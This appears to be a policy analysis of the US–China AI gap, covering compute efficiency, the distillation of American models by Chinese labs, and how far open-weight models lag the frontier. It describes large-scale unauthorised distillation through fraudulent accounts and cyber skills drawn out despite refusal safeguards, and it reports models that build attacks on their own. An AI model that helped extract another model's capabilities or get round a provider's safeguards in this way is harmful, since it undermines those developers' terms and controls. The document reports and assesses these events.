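One way to measure the rate of improvement is to pick a capability level, find the model that reached it with the least compute in each period, and see how quickly that compute falls. For example, DeepSeek reported that V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months older and had used about twelve times as much compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall fiftyfold in a year. But this estimate is based on only two models and a rough guess at GPT-4o's compute, and OpenAI may not have been trying to build GPT-4o with as little compute as possible.

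With more models the estimates become steadier, though they still disagree:

- Gundlach and colleagues calculate 2.1 times a year for 2012 to 2023, while an earlier study that they re-examined had found 2.8.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of between roughly three and four times a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.
- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5 by comparing two families of open models.
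- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from a subjectively weighted average of the trends at different capability levels, and 16 from their median.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the best current estimate, a personal best guess of tenfold a year with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. It is higher than most other estimates partly because it includes post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. Much of the recent improvement came from those stages, but older estimates mostly leave them out. The interval is so wide because developers rarely publish their compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy. The statistical estimates also rest on doubtful assumptions. One is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. By one calculation, correcting that assumption could make the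 growth rate in one well-known study up to nine times slower.

### Why efficiency doesn't close the gap by itself

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why chip controls could keep holding developers back even if the compute requirement falls tenfold a year. An increase in efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets developers with less compute reach capabilities that only the leaders had before. The performance effect lets everyone, including the leaders, build a better model with the compute they already have.

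Suppose a leader has 60,000 chips and a follower has 10,000, and model quality depends on the number of chips multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, the follower can match the leader's current model in about 20 months, and if it improves tenfold a year, in nine months. But the leader uses the same improvements, so its advantage stays at six to one. Faster progress shortens the lag in months without narrowing the capability gap, which is roughly what has happened to Chinese models since 2023. Nine months is a little longer than most lags measured since the start of 2025, though the calculation is crude and the match could be luck.

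The basic argument assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each of these assumptions. Leaders have usually increased their spending faster than others and keep more of their methods secret than they used to, which widens the gap. Publishing a model's weights narrows it, because followers can use the model without paying to train it.

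Followers can also catch up where useful performance has a ceiling. Once a model recognizes handwritten digits correctly more than 99 percent of the time, more compute hardly helps. Chinese and American models score almost the same on mathematics competitions, probably because the tests have such a ceiling, though research mathematics has no obvious one.

Reasoning models are a good test of the argument because OpenAI, which faced no chip restrictions, introduced them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 soon after, so the access effect was fast. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability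 score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. OpenAI also used this kind of post-training to build GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks and probably took less compute.

Leading developers' extra chips also let them run far more experiments. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that the largest data center at the end of 2025 could complete that many runs in a month. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have needed about a year for one run on the scale of GPT-4 Turbo.

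The leaders' progress may have sped up since. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They use log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

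It is unclear how much of this comes from efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that greater compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and much more compute at once. Either explanation is bad news for followers, who may lack OpenAI's methods if efficiency is responsible and need more chips if scale is.

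### Whether the gains depend on scale

Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with modern and older designs. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM that it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the later refinements they tested, such as newer ways of encoding word order, gave about the same small gain at every size.

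They then extended these trends to the scale of a large 2023 training run and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Most of it came from switching to Transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of training data. At a scale about a million times smaller, the total gain might be only twentyfold. So a university or small company with few chips has benefited much less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest. It may also miss valuable ideas that hardly help in small experiments.

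The evidence for this is fairly thin. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate by a factor of more than 100,000. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the following years without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

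DeepSeek and Moonshot use both of the big changes and are far above the scale at which those changes start to help. Dependence on scale therefore hinders a newcomer with a few hundred chips much more than it hinders the leading Chinese laboratories.

Kimi K3 shows that those laboratories still want larger models. Its model card lists 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the main training run took about 10²⁵ operations. Matching Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, would have taken about 35 trillion tokens.

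*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that changes to K3's design and training data made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, it would have had the benefit of about eight times K2's compute, with a factor of roughly three coming from its larger size and 2.5 from efficiency. K3 also marks a return to bigger models, at least among Chinese developers that had kept to about 35 billion active parameters.

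In September 2025, Epoch AI had predicted that OpenAI would similarly return to increasing its total training compute. Post-training had been such a small share of the total that developers could multiply it without adding much overall. At the rate it was growing, they could do this for only about another year before having to increase the total again. If so, developers behind the frontier had an unusually good opportunity to catch up in 2025, when the best new methods needed little compute.

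### Whether scarcity bred efficiency

Many people concluded from V3 that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be inventive. DeepSeek's account partly supports this. Zhao and colleagues describe several design decisions as responses to the H800's slower links. They also write that their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but that DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". A comparison with Meta also lends the view some support. Meta could buy as many chips as it could afford, and its Llama 3.1 405B used all its parameters for every token, so it needed about ten times as many operations per token as V3.

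But most of the underlying ideas came from companies with plenty of chips. Google researchers developed much of the modern mixture of experts, and DeepSeek credits earlier researchers with the idea of training a model to predict several tokens at once. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and its Blackwell chips have built-in support for scaling small groups of numbers separately. According to Pilz and colleagues, the American company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of its original training cost. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge.

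Even the limit of four servers per token is only partly a response to the controls. It reduces traffic between servers, whereas the export rules slowed the links inside them. The limit would also have been useful on H100s, because their internal links are faster. The decision not to split multiplications across chips is a clearer response, since DeepSeek says it made that choice because of the H800's limited links. Some of the engineering also left less capacity for calculation, because up to 20 of each H800's processing units handled communication during training.

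The controls probably influenced which efficiency improvements DeepSeek worked on and how urgently. There is no good evidence that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient than American ones, because American companies stopped publishing most of their methods. OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. DeepSeek has released its code for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between the experts in mixture-of-experts models, so American laboratories can use it on their much larger supply of chips.

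## Distillation: learning from a stronger model's answers

A developer short of chips can also save compute through distillation, which means training its own model, the student, on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, the teacher. The student's developer pays only for the answers, not for the big training run and failed experiments that went into the teacher. A former Alibaba engineer explained in a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), that an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, because a Chinese team can then keep the answer and reuse it.

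A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. If that is correct, the short lags of recent years depend on continued access to American models and would grow if American companies could cut off that access.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It filters out bad answers, for example by running the teacher's code to see whether it works. It then trains the student to predict each remaining answer one token at a time, as the student earlier learned to predict ordinary text. The amount of data can be small. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages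 for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

The training formula depends on how much of the teacher the developer can see. Before it writes a token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. If the teacher's probabilities p are visible, the developer adjusts the student's probabilities q to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w), summed over every token w that could come next.

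Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is", and the teacher gives "sunny" 70 percent, "warm" 20 percent and "cold" 10 percent. A student that gives them 40, 40 and 20 percent has a loss of 0.99. The lowest possible loss is 0.80, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's.

If the developer sees only the text, the loss is −ln q(w*), where w* is the token the teacher wrote. Here that would probably be "sunny", and the student's loss would be −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Training then makes "sunny" more likely, but the student learns nothing from this example about whether the teacher gives "warm" a higher probability than "cold". Averaged over very many answers, this loss equals the first, so a student can learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs more text.

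Distillation originally meant the first method, which comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this method is impossible with models such as Claude, because their owners don't show customers the necessary probabilities. Most of what people now call distillation is training on text.

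The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, and two sets of mathematics problems. Before further training, the model solved 0.8 percent of GSM8K, the easier set. Training on only questions and final answers raised this to 3.4 percent, while training on worked solutions from American models raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. The initial score suggests that the model often failed to set out an answer at all, so part of the gain may have come from learning the format.

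On the harder set, MATH, training on final answers alone raised the student's score from 1 to 11 percent, and training on worked solutions raised it only to between 12 and 16 percent. The student was probably too small to learn much more from the worked solutions.

Anthropic ran a similar test with far stronger models. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning lowered the score by almost nine points, but the student still did well.

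A teacher can also grade the student's answers. The developer gives the teacher a question, the student's answer and a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and the teacher returns a score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is useful for legal advice or essays, which an ordinary program can't check. The student practices on its own answers and receives only the teacher's judgment of them.

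Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert doubts that this had much effect, because there were very few samples. He also thinks that models are unreliable graders, and that the strongest ones cost too much to use this way.

### When distillation breaks the rules

Distillation is legal and very common. AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the owners of many open-weight models let anyone train on the outputs. American companies also train on these outputs. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

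OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese company that trains on Claude's answers without permission therefore breaks Anthropic's terms, though training on an open-weight model's answers could be proper. Whether breaking the terms in this way is also intellectual property theft is disputed. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model developers used to worry about breaking such terms, but that no provider took action against the smaller ones.

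### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning from its models to build R1. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies sought different capabilities. MiniMax wanted Claude's skill as a coding agent, and it moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

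In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) gives the number of accounts as almost 25,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists much larger numbers from a report that Anthropic published in September. All the counts in this table are Anthropic's:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
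|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Moonshot | reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| MiniMax | reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
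| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so those figures can't be added together. Some of the growth since February may also reflect better detection.

The White House also accused Moonshot on July 22, six days after the company announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. According to Chow (2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to train K3, and AI researchers disagreed about whether there had been enough time to do so.

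Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and by eWeek's dates the US government restricted Fable 5 on June 12, within days of its launch. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 in the last stages of K3's training but is very unlikely to have used it in pretraining. Lambert thinks it likely had no impact on K3. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of someone illicitly distilling a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

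In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge and broadened it. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The advisory is careless in places. For instance, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, long after both models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

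Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported in November that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, and researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distill American models. These findings are the hardest to dispute because they rest largely on what Chinese organizations wrote themselves. But the examples involve fairly old teacher models and specific skills, so we can infer little from them about how a flagship model such as K3 was trained.

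China's government rejects the accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distill Chinese models. In private, at a meeting in Chengdu also in July, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

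### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic sells the product it says Chinese companies are copying. It was also preparing to go public, and an IPO expert told Fortune (2026) that the Alibaba affair could help it appeal to investors by making it look strategically important. The affair could also hurt, since investors may wonder how long its advantage will last if competitors can buy its models' answers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found little online sympathy for Anthropic, which had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

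Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls, and it cites distillation in their defense. In its February post, it argues that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. US officials have the same motive, because their policy looks better if China is copying rather than innovating. These motives don't make the counts false. Anthropic says it traced each of the February campaigns to a specific laboratory with high confidence, and that blocking distillers has cost it meaningful revenue. But only Anthropic has the records, and the claim it has the most interest in, about how much the copying helped, is also the hardest to check.

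### How much a student gains

Lambert converted the February figures into tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, they come to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, nearly all for MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of this sort in its post-training, and Lambert says ten times as much would have been reasonable. So MiniMax and Moonshot had enough to improve a model meaningfully. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

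At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, a sizable fraction of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. That estimate may be too high, because the three security agencies write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests shorter exchanges if they chose their words carefully. The number of tokens is also a poor guide to how much the student model benefits. Developers throw much of the material away, and the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Lambert says that adding one teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse for reasons nobody can predict.

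Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) made the most careful attempt to estimate the savings in compute. Part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek's own permitted experiment, in which it distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of different sizes:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
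| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH, but it kept very little on GPQA, where guessing gets about 25 percent. No student matched R1 on any of the three tests. Epoch found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more, but cut the compute needed for a given GPQA score only several-fold. Math results alone would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of distillation.

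Epoch also considered wider sets of tests. The fully open Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so that saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models are often noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch concluded that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but doubted that the reduction is tenfold.

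That would still be a lot for a Chinese laboratory. In the earlier example, a follower with a sixth of the leader's compute trailed by 20 months or nine, depending on how fast efficiency improved. If distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far, the leader's effective compute advantage falls from six times to two, and the lag falls to about eight months or four. Researchers have measured similar lags since the start of 2025. The factor of three is only an illustration, though, and the calculation leaves out what leaders gain by distilling their own larger models.

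Tarun Chhabra, who heads Anthropic's national security policy, gave a similar answer in July. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not used distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By his estimate, distillation has halved the lag. The estimate is plausible, but it comes from an interested party, and Seth gives no calculation behind it. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

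Nobody has published a direct measurement of the effect. That would require training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and comparing the results. A Chinese company may have done this privately, but outsiders don't know how many of the exchanges became training data, how much of that data survived filtering, or how many points it added to any flagship model's score.

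### Clues from the tests

Without a direct measurement of distillation, people have looked for signs of it in how models behave. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert regards this as a sign of training on Claude's outputs, since a student model also learns its teacher's stock phrases. However, Claude's text is also common on the internet, so a model could pick up some of it without anyone deliberately collecting Claude's outputs.

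The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American hacking tests. Anthropic blocks requests for help with advanced cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. A model trained on those answers would be close to Claude in most fields but far behind in hacking.

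Results on defensive work fit that explanation. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested open-weight and closed models on detecting attacks, which American companies have less reason to block. On each measure, the best open-weight and closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gap may also be small because the detection tasks are easier than breaking into a browser, and models tend to score similarly on easy tests.

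There is also evidence against The Decoder's explanation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, so the blocks evidently let some of this material through. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did even worse than K3 on the browser attacks, although Z.ai may have collected the material too late to use it in that model. A laboratory's models could also be weak at hacking because it hasn't built the practice environments, or because long, difficult tasks need more compute. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, scored far higher than K3 on another hacking benchmark only three months later. That would be odd if the missing answers were the main obstacle, unless Moonshot had found them elsewhere.

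The longer lag on private tests is even weaker evidence. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be better suited to particular benchmarks than to general use, which would produce this pattern. But training on public test questions would also produce it, without a teacher model.

### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The logic is sound, because a developer can't distill a model that doesn't exist yet. By the time it has gathered the answers, trained on them and tested the result, the leader has moved on to a newer model. If the leader keeps its best model private for a while, the other developer starts later still. Distillation can therefore shorten a developer's lag, but by itself it is very unlikely to put that developer ahead.

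No serious laboratory relies on distillation alone. The best objection to Bessent is that reinforcement learning can make a student model better than its teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point and that the large gains come afterwards. A program can check the student's practice answers even on problems the teacher couldn't solve, so the teacher's ability doesn't limit the student's.

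A better starting point helps because training needs successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the model will solve about 47 percent of the problems at least once (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). If the chance is 0.01 percent, it will solve fewer than 1 percent of them, and nearly all the computing is wasted. A few thousand good answers from a teacher can move a model from the second situation to the first. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful in this way, when a developer enters a field that is new to its model, such as research-level physics.

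Even that doesn't strictly require a teacher. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, directly from a pretrained model. The method was less efficient and the results were a bit strange, but it worked. A developer can also hire people to write the first answers. The Zyphra essay describes American laboratories as distilling from humans, since they pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write solutions. China has plenty of such experts, but its companies use American models instead, mainly because that is cheaper and quicker.

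Student models have already outperformed their teachers inside American companies. Lambert points to a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. A developer can also train a student on answers from several teachers and take the best of each. Lambert still thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model will pass the American frontier this way.

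The objection weakens Bessent's "never", but chips remain a constraint. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's answers don't reveal which of its own approaches work. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and answers bought from Anthropic can't replace them. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as this stage grows. A Chinese laboratory that distills well can reach the reinforcement learning stage cheaply, but there it faces the full shortage of compute.

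In October, Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new defenses had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Distillers can still turn to other American companies with weaker defenses, or to open-weight models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

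## How far open-weight models trail, and what downloading one gives

Open-weight models are available even to people in countries that could never afford to train one. If these models trail the frontier by only a few months, chip controls can't keep such a country's users far behind, even if its developers make no progress. Published estimates since October 2025 put the lag at about two to ten months.

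### Epoch AI's two averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed and open-weight models since January 2023. For each capability level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it measured how long after closed models open ones reached it. The average lag was 3.5 months (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch reported as about three. The lag varied a lot. By Epoch's count, open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

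The four-month estimate for January to May 2026 averages the lag over days, rather than over capability levels as the October estimate did. Epoch AI calls it slightly larger than the October figure, but this is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because four months is well within the October interval and the two figures were calculated differently.

### Public and private benchmarks

A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, from around May 2026, found longer lags. On most tests, it set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, on January 20, 2025. Across about 110 such crossings, open models trailed by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten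 months on eight private ones.

This method tends to produce longer lags than matching a new open model to the older closed model it equals. A new open model often crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models may have passed the easiest of them long before. Kimi K2.5, for example, produced one lag of about ten months, although it was closer than that to the frontier. But the same method was used for public and private tests, so it can't explain why the lag on private tests is nearly twice as long.

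The usual explanation for open models' larger gap on private tests is training toward public ones, but the tests also differ in content. The private tests include research mathematics, visual puzzles and very long programming tasks, while the public ones include school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Open models could be worse at the harder material even if nobody had trained toward any test.

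The lag measured on private tests may also be too long. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and the ARC puzzles have passed through AI companies' servers during testing. Either could have helped closed models cross thresholds early. Without that exposure, I expect the lag would still be longer on private tests than on public ones, but by less.

The longer figures look about right for unfamiliar material more generally. In September 2026, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Someone who wants a model for new work should therefore expect a lag closer to the private figure than the public one.

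### Hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months at hacking. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and seven months behind on a simulated network attack. AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025.

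GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, partly repeated them. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier.

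Epoch's October estimate of the lag is somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. It uses the scale from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of how well a model builds attacks. AISI tested a wider mix of skills, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

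### Whether the lag is shrinking

The forum analysis found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found nearly the opposite on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026.

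The trend slopes down if it starts with V3 and up if it starts a month later with R1, because R1 was a reasoning model and V3 was not. The early lags are also noisy, because the index consists of tests that are hard for today's models, and models from 2023 and 2024 score low on them.

The choice of test matters just as much. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the same index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. When it repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

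On December 3, the lag was three months. EconoTimes's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the lag on that date, not at release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag on the day its weights became public, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. There is little sign of a trend between Llama's 71 days in 2024 and K3.1 Pro's 64 in 2026.

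SemiAnalysis makes the strongest case that the gap is narrowing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras is a small sample, and the last halving depends on measuring from Opus 4.5 rather than GPT-5.2.

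Their measure also counts the lag only until an open model matches the era's first leader, and by then the frontier has moved. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the limits of benchmarks. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and champions open models, compares open and closed models in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It uses data from METR, a research group that measures the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take people. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones did. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so open models trail by 4.4 months (5.5 × log₂ 1.74). Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months, which would close the gap within a year if both trends continued.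 But Mozilla calls the calculation simplified, and Dborin's forecast shows the risk of extending such trends.

| Source | Date | Basis | Lag in months | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI since 2023 | 3 | varies widely |
| Forum analysis | around May 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 | growing since R1 |
| Forum analysis | around May 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 | growing since R1 |
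| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter test | slightly longer |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 | shrinking since V3 |
| Dborin | June 2026 | average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 | flat |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 | shrinking |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | time to match an era's first leader | 4.8–6 | halving each era |
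| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR task length | 4.4 | shrinking |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 | not given |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 | no clear trend |

The lag has probably been roughly flat since early 2025, at three to six months on general tests and longer on private ones, with large swings around individual releases. Hacking is the most likely exception, because AISI compared its results with its own earlier tests and found a shorter lag.

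### Why this is mostly the Chinese lag again

These figures are mostly the same evidence about the controls as the lags of Chinese models. Chinese models held the open-weight lead throughout Epoch's window from January to May 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro held it in December. Leaving out every non-Chinese open model barely changed the forum analysis's results for the period since July 2024.

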